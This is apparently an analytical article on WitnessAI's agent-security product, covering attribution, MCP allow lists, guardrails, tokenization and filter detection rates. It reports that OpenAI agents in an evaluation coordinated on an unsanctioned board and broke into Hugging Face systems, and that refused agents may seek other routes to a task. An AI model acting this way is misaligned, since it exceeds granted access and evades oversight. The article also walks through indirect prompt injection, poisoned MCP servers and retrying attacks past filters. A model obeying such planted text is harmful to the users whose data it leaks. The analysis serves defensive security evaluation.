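Companies may not want to decrypt all their traffic, and they can get some of the information they need without doing so. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) found that agents leave recognisable patterns in the size and timing of encrypted messages as they alternate between model requests and tool calls. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a system called AgentPrint that uses such patterns to identify which agent produced the traffic. AgentPrint's F1-score, which combines how many cases a system finds with how often its identifications are right, was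 0.866 out of 1.

The 2025 study treated these patterns as a threat to privacy, since an eavesdropper could use them. *ANT* (2026) presents the same patterns as a way for organisations to identify agents without reading what users write. It introduces a collection of agent traffic for testing such methods, and the recordings show bursts of traffic near the start of each step in an agent's work.

This could help WitnessAI's customers with agents whose traffic they don't decrypt. The pattern might show that an agent called a tool but not which customer's record it changed, so it can't replace reading the traffic. Agents that the researchers never recorded may also be much harder to recognise. WitnessAI's setup guides rely on decryption.

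### The claim to see "every interaction"

In the January announcement, WitnessAI said it provided "complete, network-level visibility into every interaction", including those of autonomous agents, but its own documentation doesn't support this. WitnessAI can record an interaction only if the traffic reaches its proxy in readable form and its software can interpret the application involved. Much of what happens inside Copilot or Agentforce doesn't reach the proxy in readable form.

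The second condition causes more ordinary problems. In January WitnessAI fixed a fault that kept prompts typed into Notion, a note-taking program, from appearing in the console, and in March it did the same for Excel Online (WitnessAI, 2026). It also corrected a fault in how it routed traffic for certain addresses (WitnessAI, 2026). Such faults are hard to avoid because WitnessAI has to interpret thousands of other companies' products, any of which can change without notice. They matter because the console looks the same whether WitnessAI missed a prompt or nobody wrote one.

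The announcement also claimed visibility into "native apps", programs installed on the computer, where it said older tools are "blind". This claim is closer to the truth, because a gateway that receives all of a laptop's traffic can cover the Copilot app as well as the browser, and Stunnel can cover some apps on other laptops. WitnessAI's *Observe All AI Usage* advertises this visibility for Windows Copilot and Office 365 "without relying on browser extensions or endpoint clients", but the company's instructions call for Stunnel when a remote employee uses Office on a Mac.

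### When customers could get the agent features

The funding announcement and Graves' post both said the agent features would be available in January 2026. That month, the trade publication MSSP Alert reported in *WitnessAI Extends Its LLM Protections to AI Agents* that Graves had told it WitnessAI was securing "hundreds of agent sessions". That is a small number for a company that said it protected hundreds of thousands of employees.

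WitnessAI's release notes from January don't mention the launch. In the notes for the day of the announcement, WitnessAI (2026) describes new severity levels for alerts but lists no agent features. It listed none on 20 January either, and on 27 January it reported no new features at all. Software companies sometimes leave limited releases out of their notes, so this doesn't prove that the agent features weren't ready. But WitnessAI's notes for 19 March did include a feature available only on request, support for OpenAI's Responses API.

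The 21 March copy of the user guide offers the agent features "by request" to organisations that want "a test drive". In June WitnessAI wrote that it had "shipped" its discovery features in January, and it made Agentic Control, which includes agent discovery, available to all customers. These statements are consistent if WitnessAI gave the features to a few customers in January and released them widely by June. WitnessAI did not mention this restriction in its January announcement, so a customer reading it could reasonably have expected the features to be switched on already.

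## How agent actions are traced to people and restricted

WitnessAI links each agent session it finds to an employee's company account, a step it calls attribution. On a laptop that uses Netskope, it can do this using the user name that the gateway adds to each message. According to WitnessAI's user guide, the product connects each agent to a user, each user to a department, and each tool call and data transfer to the person who started it.

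WitnessAI's *What is an MCP gateway?* (2026) describes how a gateway between agents and MCP servers traces agents' actions to employees. When an agent opens a session, the gateway checks the employee's login with the company's identity provider, the system that manages staff accounts. It then attaches the employee's identity to every call in the session. The article covers what gateways in general should do, so WitnessAI's product may not do all of this.

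### What the record contains

According to *Conversations*, another page of WitnessAI's user guide, a security team that opens a record sees the employee's email address and group, the AI application, the date and time, and the full text of each prompt and answer. If a prompt broke a rule, the record links to that rule. WitnessAI says the same view includes tool calls and chains of actions for agents.

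A gateway's audit entry should also record the MCP server, the tool's inputs, the policy decision and the outcome. Placeholders replace sensitive inputs, so someone reading an old entry doesn't see the original password or account number.

A record like this could have shortened the search for Joe's ticket-closing agent in Cloudflare's story. But it would appear in WitnessAI's console, and a colleague looking at a closed ticket would still see only Joe's name.

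Actions are harder to trace to a person when one agent passes work to another. If a sales manager asks an agent for a report, and that agent asks a second agent to search the customer database, the database might record only the second agent's account. Graves writes that WitnessAI attributes such actions to the person who triggered the first action, so the search would appear under the manager's name.

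WitnessAI hasn't published how it recognises that the two agents' traffic belongs together. If both run on the manager's laptop, the shared login may be enough. If the second runs on a cloud server under its own account, the request has to carry some information about the manager. The industry had no settled way to do this in February 2026, when the US standards agency NIST asked it for advice. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked how agents should act "on behalf of" people and how companies could tie an agent's actions to a human's authorisation.

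Sometimes several agents influence an action, and no single person started them all. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) cites an investigation of OpenAI agents that broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them later joined the attack. If employees' agents shared a board like that, tracing each action to the person who started the agent would miss the messages that led to the action.

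### What the record proves when an agent was misled

If an employee asks an agent to summarise a supplier's web page, a hidden instruction on the page could cause the agent to email a confidential contract to an outsider. The audit record would correctly show that the agent was working in the employee's session with the employee's permissions, but not whether the employee meant to send the contract.

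The stored prompt is evidence in the employee's favour, since it asks only for a summary. An investigator would also want the text of the web page as the agent received it. WitnessAI says its product inspects what tools return, but its descriptions of the audit entry mention only the outcome of the tool call, so it's unclear whether a customer could retrieve the whole page months later.

Even a complete log might show only that the agent read the page and then sent the email. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes a record of what happened from a record of what influenced it. Showing influence requires linking the text on the page to the contents or recipient of the email. Some research systems do this by tracking how untrusted data spreads through an agent's work. Goli, an AI engineer at the bank Capital One, recommends that companies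 record where each input came from, when the agent retrieved it and whether it affected a decision.

Many existing logs lack basic information. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test that replayed records of agents' work through a program that checks rules about the order of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never timestamps, so the program could do little more than flag risky types of action. WitnessAI's records do have timestamps, but the company doesn't say whether they also show that an employee clicked "approve" in the agent's own software.

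A record can also name someone who wasn't involved. In October 2026 an attacker exploited a flaw in the MCP server of Mittwald, a German web host. Customers used the server to manage their websites through AI assistants. The attacker read customers' session tokens, which keep users logged in. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) explains that whoever holds such a token looks like the customer to the service. A log that relied on the token would have attributed any actions the attacker took with it to the customer.

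### From identifying a call to stopping it

Graves wrote in his January post that attribution ensured policy enforcement would reflect both who started a workflow and what the agent tried to do. The product could also scan prompts and block malicious ones before they reached an agent.

WitnessAI's January features could not block an agent's tool calls. In June the company wrote that these features let a security team identify the agent, the tool and the person, but added, "They still cannot stop the call before it lands." If an agent was about to delete a database, the team could find out who had started it but couldn't use the features to prevent the deletion. Readers of the January post could easily have missed this limit.

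Agentic Control, the June release, added lists of approved and blocked MCP servers and tools. An allow list is safer than a block list because it also stops tools that nobody has thought to ban. It takes more work, though, because someone has to review each new tool before staff can use it. Cloudflare's internal portal connected 13 MCP servers in April and has since grown to 27, each with its own set of tools.

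To help with these reviews, WitnessAI added the MCP Catalog, which scores tools against "OWASP and CVE risk classes". OWASP is a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, and CVE is the public system for numbering known flaws, such as EchoLeak. If the catalogue shows that a popular server has a serious flaw, a reviewer might wait for a fix before approving it.

WitnessAI hasn't published how it calculates the scores. According to its press release, the catalogue covers "known tools", which may exclude servers that a customer's own engineers have built. A new server may also have no reported flaws because nobody has examined it.

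In its June announcement, WitnessAI promises a policy "No Admin Can Override and No Provider Can Route Around". The first part presumably means a local administrator can't undo a company-wide ban, since someone must be able to edit the list of bans. The second means an agent can't escape a ban by switching to another company's model. This is useful, but it applies only to calls WitnessAI can intercept, which excludes much of what agents do inside Copilot or Agentforce.

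### An allowed call and a refused one

In WitnessAI's article on gateways, a junior developer's agent may create a proposed code change and merge it, but may not delete a repository, the store that holds a project's code and its history. An allowed merge would go through these steps:

1. The developer starts the agent, and the gateway links the session to the developer's account.
2. The agent asks the company's source-control server for its tools. The gateway removes `delete_repository` from the list and checks the descriptions of the other tools for hidden instructions to the model.
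3. The developer asks the agent to submit a repair and merge it. The model first calls `create_pull_request`, which proposes the change, and then `merge_pr`.
4. The gateway checks each call against the developer's permissions and forwards it.
5. The server merges the change, and the gateway records the result.

The model might still call the deletion tool after the gateway has removed it from the list, for example because the tool's name appeared in a document. The gateway then blocks the call before it reaches the server. WitnessAI says its product returns a standard refusal that doesn't reveal which rule applied, so an attacker can't easily work out the company's rules by trial and error. The security team can see the rule in the audit entry.

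The two entries might look like this, using the fields that WitnessAI describes:

| Field | Allowed call | Refused call |
|---|---|---|
| User | the junior developer | the junior developer |
| Agent | Claude Code | Claude Code |
| Server | the company's source-control server | the company's source-control server |
| Tool | `merge_pr` | `delete_repository` |
| Input | the number of the code change | the name of the repository |
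| Decision | allowed | refused, with the name of the rule |
| Outcome | change merged | tool did not run |

This example requires different rules for different roles. The June announcement describes a single list for the whole organisation and doesn't specify whether it can vary by role. If it can't, a company would have to either allow deletion for everyone's agents or forbid it even for senior developers' agents.

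Where a proxy can block a tool call depends on where the MCP server runs. If the server is remote, the proxy can refuse the agent's request to it. If the server runs on the developer's laptop, that request may never cross the network, so the proxy would have to act earlier, either by removing the tool from the list sent to the model or by stopping the model's reply before it reaches the laptop. WitnessAI hasn't explained which method it uses.

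### Approved tools can still do harm

The junior developer's agent can't delete the repository, but it can use approved tools to propose a change that deletes every file in it and then merge that change. The company could recover the files from the repository's history, but if merging triggers deployment, the live service might already be down. Cloudflare disabled merging for its agents because merging can trigger deployment, while WitnessAI's example allows even a junior developer's agent to merge.

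An agent that is refused a tool might also look for another way to finish its task, such as running a command on the laptop that has the same effect. Goli argues that companies should be able to see when this happens.

An allow list can't solve these problems because it approves tools without checking what they are used for. An agent allowed to send email can send a contract to a customer or to a thief. WitnessAI acknowledges that risky behaviour often consists of calls that look legitimate individually, and says a gateway should also consider the rest of the session and the apparent intent. That requires interpretation, which is much less certain than checking a name against a list.

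### An approved server that changed

In September 2025 a developer published an MCP server called `postmark-mcp` on npm, a public library of JavaScript software. It let AI assistants send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. The developer had copied the name and code of Postmark's own server, which was on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Postmark later confirmed that it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its own server on npm.

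The security company Koi, which discovered the problem, found that the first 15 versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line that secretly copied every outgoing email to an address the developer controlled. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, also lists that version as the first malicious one.

The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September, so it was harmless for about two days. Koi's post gives the impression that many developers had trusted it in their work for a long time. Koi estimated that 300 organisations were losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, based on 1,500 downloads a week and guesses about how many led to active use. The Hacker News gives 1,643 downloads in total, and nobody has published a count of actual victims.

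An allow list would have stopped the package if nobody had approved it. But if a company had approved it on 16 September, an employee who installed the update could have asked an agent the next day to email an invoice to a customer. The agent would have called the approved tool with the right address and text. The server's own code added the hidden recipient afterwards, so the audit entry would have shown a normal email sent by an authorised person.

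WitnessAI records the version of each server it discovers, so a customer might have noticed the change from 1.0.15 to 1.0.16. The company doesn't say whether allowing a server approves only a particular version or later versions too. The MCP Catalog probably wouldn't have helped at first, since the entry in the public database appeared nine days after the malicious release.

Approving a particular version of a server is not always enough, because its dependencies, the other software packages it relies on, can still change. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports tests by the security company Corelight on a server set to run one fixed version. Over five weeks, the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, and 23 of its 69 packages changed while its own version number stayed the same. Corelight then froze five servers and all their dependencies,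 and started them 457 times in two weeks without any change. But frozen software does not get security fixes, so someone has to keep checking for them.

Some malicious servers do damage before an agent uses them. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes servers that were disguised as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges and launched data-stealing software on Windows before the first tool call. A rule that checks tool calls would have run too late to stop the launch. To prevent this, the company has to stop the employee from installing or starting the server.

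### Narrow credentials

A company can also limit what an agent's login allows. If the junior developer's agent has a token that permits merging but not deletion, the source-control service blocks any attempt to delete the repository. This doesn't depend on WitnessAI monitoring the traffic, so it also works if the agent uses the laptop's command line or runs in another company's cloud, provided the agent can't obtain a broader login.

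In the Mittwald breach, each stolen token gave access to every project the customer could reach, and Mittwald counted 56 compromised projects. Martin (2026) reports in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* that the attacker went undetected for eight days. A token limited to one project, or to reading data, would have let the attacker do less. David recommends such tokens for any MCP server.

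An agent's permissions are hard to set in advance because it decides during a task which tools it needs. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent fails and employees ask for broader ones. Booth and colleagues' open questions include how companies can give an agent the least access it needs when its actions are hard to predict.

Separate accounts for agents would make it easier to give them fewer permissions than their users have. Cloudflare decided against separate accounts because Roe-Meschke and Johnson thought a second set of permissions would add work and make it less clear who was responsible for each agent. Instead, it restricts its agents through the tools they use.

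Narrow credentials would not have prevented the thefts through `postmark-mcp`, because the server needed permission to send email and the same permission let it send the extra copies. The evidence was in the customers' email logs, which Koi and Postmark both told users to check.

### Checks at the tool

Cloudflare's control system, WriteGuard, works on the company's own MCP servers. It assigns each tool to one of four risk levels: read only, minimal impact, contained write and critical. Reading a code change is at the lowest level, adding a comment is a contained write, and merging is critical. If an agent calls a disabled tool, such as the one for merging, WriteGuard blocks the call before the tool's code runs and records the attempt.

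WriteGuard also labels comments and other text that agents write as the work of an agent acting on behalf of a named person. Colleagues can see the label in the application itself, without opening a security console. WitnessAI's announcements don't mention a similar feature. WriteGuard's audit entries include the server, tool, risk level, outcome, user, agent software and duration, but leave out values marked as secret.

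Because the check happens at the server, it covers every agent that uses the server through Cloudflare's portal, whatever network the agent is on. It can't control a server that an employee downloads and runs on a laptop. WitnessAI may detect that server from the traffic to the model, so each approach can cover cases the other misses.

WriteGuard sends audit entries separately from the tool's response so that the agent doesn't have to wait for them. An action can therefore finish before its record arrives. Cloudflare is still asking customers how strong a delivery guarantee they need for these entries. Outside Cloudflare, WriteGuard is available only to selected customers in a private beta.

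## How prompts and responses are classified and blocked

WitnessAI interprets what people write to AI models and what the models write back. This lets it distinguish an employee asking ChatGPT to explain a contract from one asking it to rewrite a contract, which isn't possible with a list of approved tool names. Customers control this through policies, which determine whose traffic the product checks, and guardrails, which do the checking.

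### Policies and guardrails

WitnessAI's *Policies Overview* describes a policy as a container for rules. It lists the users it covers, the models they might write to and the guardrails that apply. A bank could have one policy for traders who use ChatGPT and another for programmers who use Claude. When a conversation matches a policy, WitnessAI passes the text to that policy's guardrails, which can take four actions:

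- **Allow:** the prompt goes through.
- **Warn:** the employee sees a message, which the company can write itself.
- **Route:** WitnessAI sends the prompt to a different model from the one the employee chose.
- **Block:** the prompt doesn't reach any model.

Routing lets the company avoid a risk without refusing the employee's prompt. Someone who asks ChatGPT for technical support might get an answer from the company's own support model. An employee whose prompt is refused might ask the same question on a personal phone, where WitnessAI can't monitor it.

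Each guardrail looks for one kind of problem, and not all of them offer every action:

| Guardrail | What it looks for | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral Activity | what the user is trying to do | allow, warn, route, block |
| Data Protection | confidential data in prompts | warn, route, block; can also replace the data |
| Model Protection | jailbreaks and prompt injection | allow, warn, block |
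| Risk Analysis | prompts about data theft, harmful code, violence and similar topics | allow, warn, block |
| Harmful Response Prevention (beta) | answers involving self-harm, harm to others or illegal activity | allow, warn, block |
| Model Identity Protection | answers that don't fit the model's assigned identity | allow, block |

A seventh guardrail, also in beta, scores an employee's behaviour over many prompts and can only raise alerts.

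According to WitnessAI's *Policy Precedence*, the product works down a list of policies and stops at the first one that matches. Suppose the first policy warns all staff who ask about salaries, and the second blocks contractors from sending customer data to ChatGPT. A contractor whose prompt does both would get only a warning, because WitnessAI would never reach the second policy. Administrators therefore need to put their strictest policies near the top. WitnessAI always applies its list of banned apps first.

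One guardrail can also block a prompt that another allows. In release notes from June 2025, WitnessAI (2025) said it had fixed how the product handles such conflicts, so that the prompt is blocked.

The available actions also depend on the AI application. When WitnessAI added support for Claude's website in October 2025, it could block prompts there but couldn't yet reroute them or replace sensitive data, according to WitnessAI (2025). A company that relied on replacement would have had to either block prompts containing sensitive data or let Anthropic receive the data.

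### How a rule recognises intent

The Behavioral Activity guardrail uses intent classification, which sorts prompts by what the user is trying to do. The analyst firm Intellyx gives the example of a company that lets only its legal team create or modify contracts. A filter for the word "contract" would stop a salesperson from asking what a contract clause means, but would miss a request to "draw up terms for the new supplier".

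Ali, Spencer and colleagues (2026), in *User Configurable, Intention Driven Dynamic Guardrail System*, a US patent application assigned to WitnessAI, describe a way to do this. The company stores each rule as a label, a definition in ordinary language and an action. An encoder, a model that turns text into a numerical representation of its meaning, processes the prompt *x* and the definition *d* of each rule. It then gives each pair a similarity score, *s(x, d)*. The rule with the highest score applies, provided that the score is above a preset threshold *t*:

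*k* = the rule *i* with the largest *s(x, dᵢ)*; apply the action of rule *k* if *s(x, dₖ)* > *t*

This example uses three rules, a threshold of 0.60 and invented scores. In prompt A, a programmer pastes in the code that calculates interest on customers' loans and asks the model to tidy it up. Prompt B asks for the capital of Peru. Prompt C asks the model to add a clause to the sales director's contract giving her a 10% raise.

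| Label | Definition | Action | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | The user shares the company's program code | route to internal model | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Salaries | The user discusses what a member of staff is paid | block | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Contracts | The user asks the model to write or change a contract | warn | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.76 |

Prompt A goes to the internal model. Prompt B matches no rule because none of its scores reaches 0.60. Prompt C gets a warning because "Contracts" has the highest score, even though "Salaries" is also above the threshold and would have blocked it. The method picks the closest description, whether or not it has the strictest action. If the company raised the threshold to 0.80, prompt C would get no warning.

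### Why new rules need no retraining

An ordinary classifier learns a fixed set of categories from labelled examples. To add a category, its developers usually have to collect more examples and retrain it. The encoder in the patent application learns only to compare a text with a definition. The rules are stored in a separate database, so a bank can add a rule against discussing a planned merger without changing the encoder, which then compares the next prompt with the new definition as well. The same method can check a model's answer before the user sees it.

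This makes rules quick to add, but they may not work well. If staff call the merger "Bluebird", an encoder that wasn't trained on that code name may not connect it with a definition that mentions only a merger. The administrator would have to add the name to the definition and then test the rule.

Researchers outside WitnessAI have pursued the same general idea. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2026) presents models that judge text against policies their users write, whereas standard models use fixed categories of harm. As an example of the problem with fixed categories, the University of Maryland, which developed DynaGuard with Capital One, describes moderation tools that repeatedly flagged a medical chatbot's discussion of anatomy as sexually explicit.

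### Whether the product works this way

The application doesn't prove that WitnessAI's product uses this method, since companies also apply for patents on methods they don't sell. A third-party copy gives a filing date of 19 December 2025 and a publication date of 7 May 2026, exactly 18 months after the first related filing in November 2024. The US patent office normally publishes applications at that point, whether or not an examiner has approved them. Only the office's own record would confirm the current status of the claims.

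The product's documentation partly matches the application. In November 2025, WitnessAI (2025) introduced a feature that suggests rules when administrators describe a policy in ordinary language. The feature is also meant to help them avoid overlapping rules, such as "Executive compensation" and "Salary questions", the kind of overlap that affected prompt C.

But according to WitnessAI's *Behavioral Activity GuardRail*, the guardrail reads the rules from top to bottom and applies the first one that matches, without evaluating the rest. If "Salaries" came before "Contracts", the guardrail would block prompt C. The product might still use an encoder to decide whether each rule matches, but unlike the method in the patent application, it wouldn't then pick the highest score.

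The classifier has also changed. WitnessAI's *June 9, 2025* (2025) says that the intentions the classifier assigned had been so specific to each prompt that they were hard to categorize. This suggests that the product used to write a new description for each prompt instead of comparing the prompt with a list of definitions, as the method above does. The application covers both approaches.

Either version could mishandle exceptions. WitnessAI's November notes give the example of a rule that forbids sharing code but allows regular expressions, which are short patterns for searching text. A prompt containing a regular expression might score highly against the rule's definition because the definition mentions regular expressions, even though only to permit them. Administrators can't assume that an encoder will handle this correctly, though a good one may.

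### Replacing an identity number and restoring it

The Data Protection guardrail can let a prompt through after removing the sensitive part. This is data tokenization, which replaces a sensitive value with a stand-in before a model sees it. (It has nothing to do with the tokens, or word fragments, that language models predict.)

Suppose an employee asks ChatGPT to write to a customer about a loan and includes the customer's Social Security number, which many US companies use to identify people. WitnessAI's *Data Protection GuardRail* lists these numbers among the data the product can replace. The prompt would go through these steps:

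1. The guardrail finds the number and puts a placeholder in its place. For a card number, the example in WitnessAI's *Input API* is `TEMPLATE_CREDIT_CARD_1`, in square brackets.
2. WitnessAI supplies an extra instruction for the model, telling it to keep any placeholders exactly as they are and not to invent new ones.
3. ChatGPT writes the letter with the placeholder where the number should go.
4. WitnessAI finds the placeholder in the answer and puts the real number back. WitnessAI's *Complete API* names this step the "deanonymizer".

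The employee sees an ordinary letter, and OpenAI never receives the number. It does receive the rest of the prompt, including the customer's job and home town, which might still identify her. WitnessAI also has to keep the real number long enough to restore it, so the employee's company is trusting WitnessAI with data it didn't want to give OpenAI.

Restoring the original value depends on the model copying the placeholder correctly. None of WitnessAI's published API examples shows a restored value. The sample answer in *Text-Completion API* still contains two placeholders, and in the example for the final step, the deanonymizer finds nothing to restore. These are only illustrations for developers, but an engineer would want to test restoration before relying on it.

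The guardrail can replace only what it recognises. A Social Security number has a standard format, but a customer number may look like any other string of digits. Since March 2026, WitnessAI has let customers define their own types of sensitive data and has added Australian tax file and Medicare numbers. Confidential names are harder to recognise because a word like "Paris" might be a city, a person or a secret project. WitnessAI (2026) gave this example in July when it announced NER-D, a model that uses the surrounding conversation to tell such meanings apart. The company planned to connect NER-D to data tokenization "in the coming months".

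The November 2025 release can scan PDFs, Office documents and text files that employees attach to prompts in some applications, and it blocks any file too large to scan. It doesn't scan files that a model sends back, so if the employee asks for the letter as a Word document, the placeholder might still be in it.

### When an agent needs the real number

A model can write a letter without the customer's Social Security number, but an agent can't use a placeholder to find her in a database. Graves writes that with tokenization, neither the agent nor the tools and databases it uses receive the real value. If an employee asks an agent to look up the customer by her Social Security number and change her address, the agent would search with the placeholder and the search would fail. The agent might then report that the customer doesn't exist, or create a second record with the placeholder as her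 Social Security number.

Replacing numbers with placeholders can also make comparisons fail. WitnessAI's API example contains the same American Express number twice, once with hyphens and once without, and the product gives it two different placeholders. A model that receives this text can't match the two to one card, so an agent looking for duplicate payments could miss them.

One solution is to put the real number back after the model requests the search but before the request reaches the database. The model's provider still wouldn't see the number, although the software would have to replace it again if the database returned it. Engineers who build their own agent could do this because their software has the original prompt. WitnessAI's documentation doesn't describe this as a feature for agents that the customer didn't build, such as Claude with a plug-in.

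Restoring the real number for every tool would remove much of the protection. An attacker who takes control of an agent that has only placeholders can't make it send the real number. But if the software restores values in every tool call, the attacker can have the agent email the placeholder to an outside address, and the software will fill in the number. Engineers would need to allow restoration for the customer database but not for email.

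A company can also avoid the problem by sending such tasks to an internal model with the number left in. Or staff can replace the number with an internal customer reference, which is of little use to an outsider.

### The two checks for custom agents

WitnessAI's June announcement describes two checks for companies whose own agents send text to WitnessAI for scanning. The first scans for attacks and replaces personal data and secrets before the agent acts. The second filters the agent's output before it reaches a user or another tool.

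WitnessAI's *API Reference* describes four types of request that a developer's software can make, and two of them correspond closely to these checks. With the Input request, the software submits the user's prompt and gets back a safe version, the guardrail results and a flag that shows whether to block the prompt. WitnessAI doesn't forward the prompt to a model at this stage. With the Complete request, the software submits the model's answer for checking. A third request sends the safe prompt to the model, and the fourth combines all three steps, which is simpler but doesn't let the developer's software intervene between them.

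WitnessAI's proxy can block a prompt itself, but with the Input request, the customer's software has to read the flag and stop. If a programmer leaves out that step, the agent will continue even when WitnessAI correctly detects an attack.

The software should use the flag, not the risk score, to decide whether to block a prompt. In the documentation's example, a prompt with card numbers gets a risk score of 3, the highest possible, but isn't flagged for blocking because the customer set the Data Protection guardrail to warn. The prompt can continue with placeholders in it.

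According to the timestamps in this example, replacing the card numbers took about 8 milliseconds, checking for prompt injection about 61 milliseconds, and working out the topic about 0.6 seconds. This is a single example from August 2025, so the product's normal speed may differ, but a delay of half a second per call would noticeably slow an agent that makes dozens of calls.

Developers also have to decide what happens when a check fails to run. The response includes a count of guardrails that couldn't execute, so the software can stop if the count is above zero. It also includes a count of guardrails that timed out, but the documentation marks that count as "not currently used", so a zero there doesn't prove that every check finished.

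### Whether WitnessAI checks what tools return

Indirect prompt injection often reaches an agent in the result of a tool call, after the first check and before the second. In the earlier example of the supplier's web page, the employee's request for a summary is harmless and passes the first check. The hidden instruction arrives only when the agent fetches the page. Checking the summary afterwards does not help if the agent has already emailed the contract.

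WitnessAI's June announcement describes an attacker hiding an instruction in a document that an agent later fetches, "with nothing typed into any prompt the user sees". But the only checks it describes are one before the agent acts and one on the agent's output. In its article on MCP gateways, WitnessAI says its product also inspects what tools return.

WitnessAI's product documentation doesn't confirm that it scans tool results for attacks. Every example in *Model Protection GuardRail* is a prompt submitted to a model, such as one telling it to ignore its instructions and disclose confidential data. *Harmful Response Prevention GuardRail (Beta)* covers checking a model's responses for dangerous or illegal content, which wouldn't include an instruction to forward a contract. The Input request has one field for the text of a prompt and none for a tool's result. The March 2026 release notes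 describe capturing Claude Code's tool calls as a way to see activity and don't mention scanning the results for attacks.

Most of this documentation predates Agentic Control, so WitnessAI may have since added a check for instructions planted in tool results. It often has access to these results because they can pass through its proxy on their way to the model. A customer should ask whether the Model Protection guardrail scans them, and test it by planting a harmless instruction in a document.

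Engineers with a custom agent could submit each tool result through the Input request as if it were a prompt. This would add another delay to every call, and data tokenization might replace values in the result that the agent needs for its next step. It also wouldn't help employees who use agents built by other companies.

Other products document this check explicitly. LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting applications to AI models, lets customers run a guardrail on the text an MCP server returns. The guardrail can mask part of the text or reject the whole result. Wazuh's *Agentic / MCP proxy* describes a program that starts an MCP server on the user's behalf and inspects traffic in both directions. The proxy could cover a server on an employee's laptop, but only if someone has set up the server to start through it.

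Checking a tool's output can't undo what the tool has already done. If the tool deleted a file, blocking its confirmation message won't restore the file. The check can still keep a malicious web page from reaching the model if the filter recognises the instruction on the page.

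## How far such filters can be relied on

When WitnessAI announced Agentic Control in June 2026, it said its platform "delivers a 99.3% true positive rate on employee AI guardrails". The true positive rate is the share of real violations or attacks that a detector catches, so these guardrails would miss 7 in every 1,000.

### What the 99.3% covers

The figure applies to guardrails on employees' use of AI, which look for things like a salesperson rewriting a contract or a clerk pasting in a Social Security number. It isn't a rate for attacks on agents, although a reader of an announcement about agents could easily take it for one.

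WitnessAI didn't say how many prompts its test set contained, who wrote them or who decided which ones were violations. A rate of 99.3% could mean one miss in 143 prompts or 70 in 10,000, and the first would be much weaker evidence. The rate could also be high because most of the violations were easy to catch. If 95% of them were card numbers and the guardrails caught them all, the guardrails could miss one in seven of the other, harder cases and still score 99.3%.

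The company also left out the false positive rate, the share of harmless items that a detector flags. The true positive rate means little without it, since a filter that blocks everything catches every attack.

Ten months earlier, *Witness Protect* (August 2025), a WitnessAI datasheet, had described the same number differently, as "99.3% true positive guardrails for model protection". Model Protection is the guardrail against jailbreaks and prompt injection. It seems more likely that WitnessAI reused one result than that two sets of guardrails happened to get the same score.

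According to WitnessAI's documentation, Model Protection is for a company's internal models and those it exposes to the public. A marketplace listing on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, prices it separately from the employee product, which is billed per user, and the agent-monitoring product, which is billed per agent. A company that pays only for employee monitoring may therefore not have the prompt injection filter.

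In a press release of 20 August 2025, WitnessAI (2025) separately advertised "over 99% effective identification of prompt injections". The company said it had improved its defences using two years of synthetic prompts and continuous simulated attacks, but it didn't describe a test. If the test prompts came from the same source as the training prompts, a high score would be unsurprising.

On WitnessAI's website, *Protect Your AI Agents, Models, and Chatbots* advertises a lower figure, a 97% "reduction in model manipulation", without giving a baseline. Elsewhere, the company calls this a "97% attack prevention rate". Rivals make similar claims. CrowdStrike's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* claims "up to 99% efficacy", which a footnote attributes to internal testing.

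### How many alarms would be real

Suppose a company's employees and agents send 1,000,000 prompts, of which 100 are attacks. A filter with a 99.3% true positive rate catches about 99 of them. If it also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless prompts, the security team gets 9,999 false alarms, and only about 1% of the filter's alarms are real.

The general formula, for *a* attacks, *h* harmless prompts, a true positive rate *t* and a false positive rate *f*, is:

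share of alarms that are real = *at* / (*at* + *hf*)

| False positive rate | False alarms | Attacks caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 99 | about 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99 | about 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 99 | about 50% |

Raising the true positive rate to 100% would catch less than one more attack, so this table depends far more on the number WitnessAI left out than on the one it published. At five minutes per alarm, an analyst would need more than 800 hours to check the alarms in the first row.

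The example assumes that attacks are rare. A public chatbot that strangers like to provoke might get one attack in every hundred prompts. Half the alarms would then be real, even with a 1% false positive rate.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the filter does next. An employee can ignore an unnecessary warning, but an agent may be unable to finish its work if the filter blocks a tool result, and agents read many tool results. If the filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless results, and its errors are independent, an agent that reads 20 harmless results has an 18% chance of having at least one blocked.

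When WitnessAI announced NER-D, its new model for finding sensitive data, it said that older tools raise false alarms, for example by mistaking an invoice total for an identification number. It promised a "significant reduction in false positives" and said NER-D beat the previous best method by 7.9 points on accuracy. But it gave no false positive rate for either the older tools or NER-D.

### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

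An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has a 0.7% chance of getting past a filter and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is:

1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50

With the 97% rate from WitnessAI's website, the chance would be about 95%. A small difference in the advertised rate therefore greatly changes a persistent attacker's odds.

Independence is only an assumption, though, and the real chance could be higher or lower. Text that was blocked once will usually be blocked again, so sending 100 copies may be no better than sending one. But an attacker who changes the text after each refusal may get better with practice. The security team may also notice the early failures and cut the attacker off.

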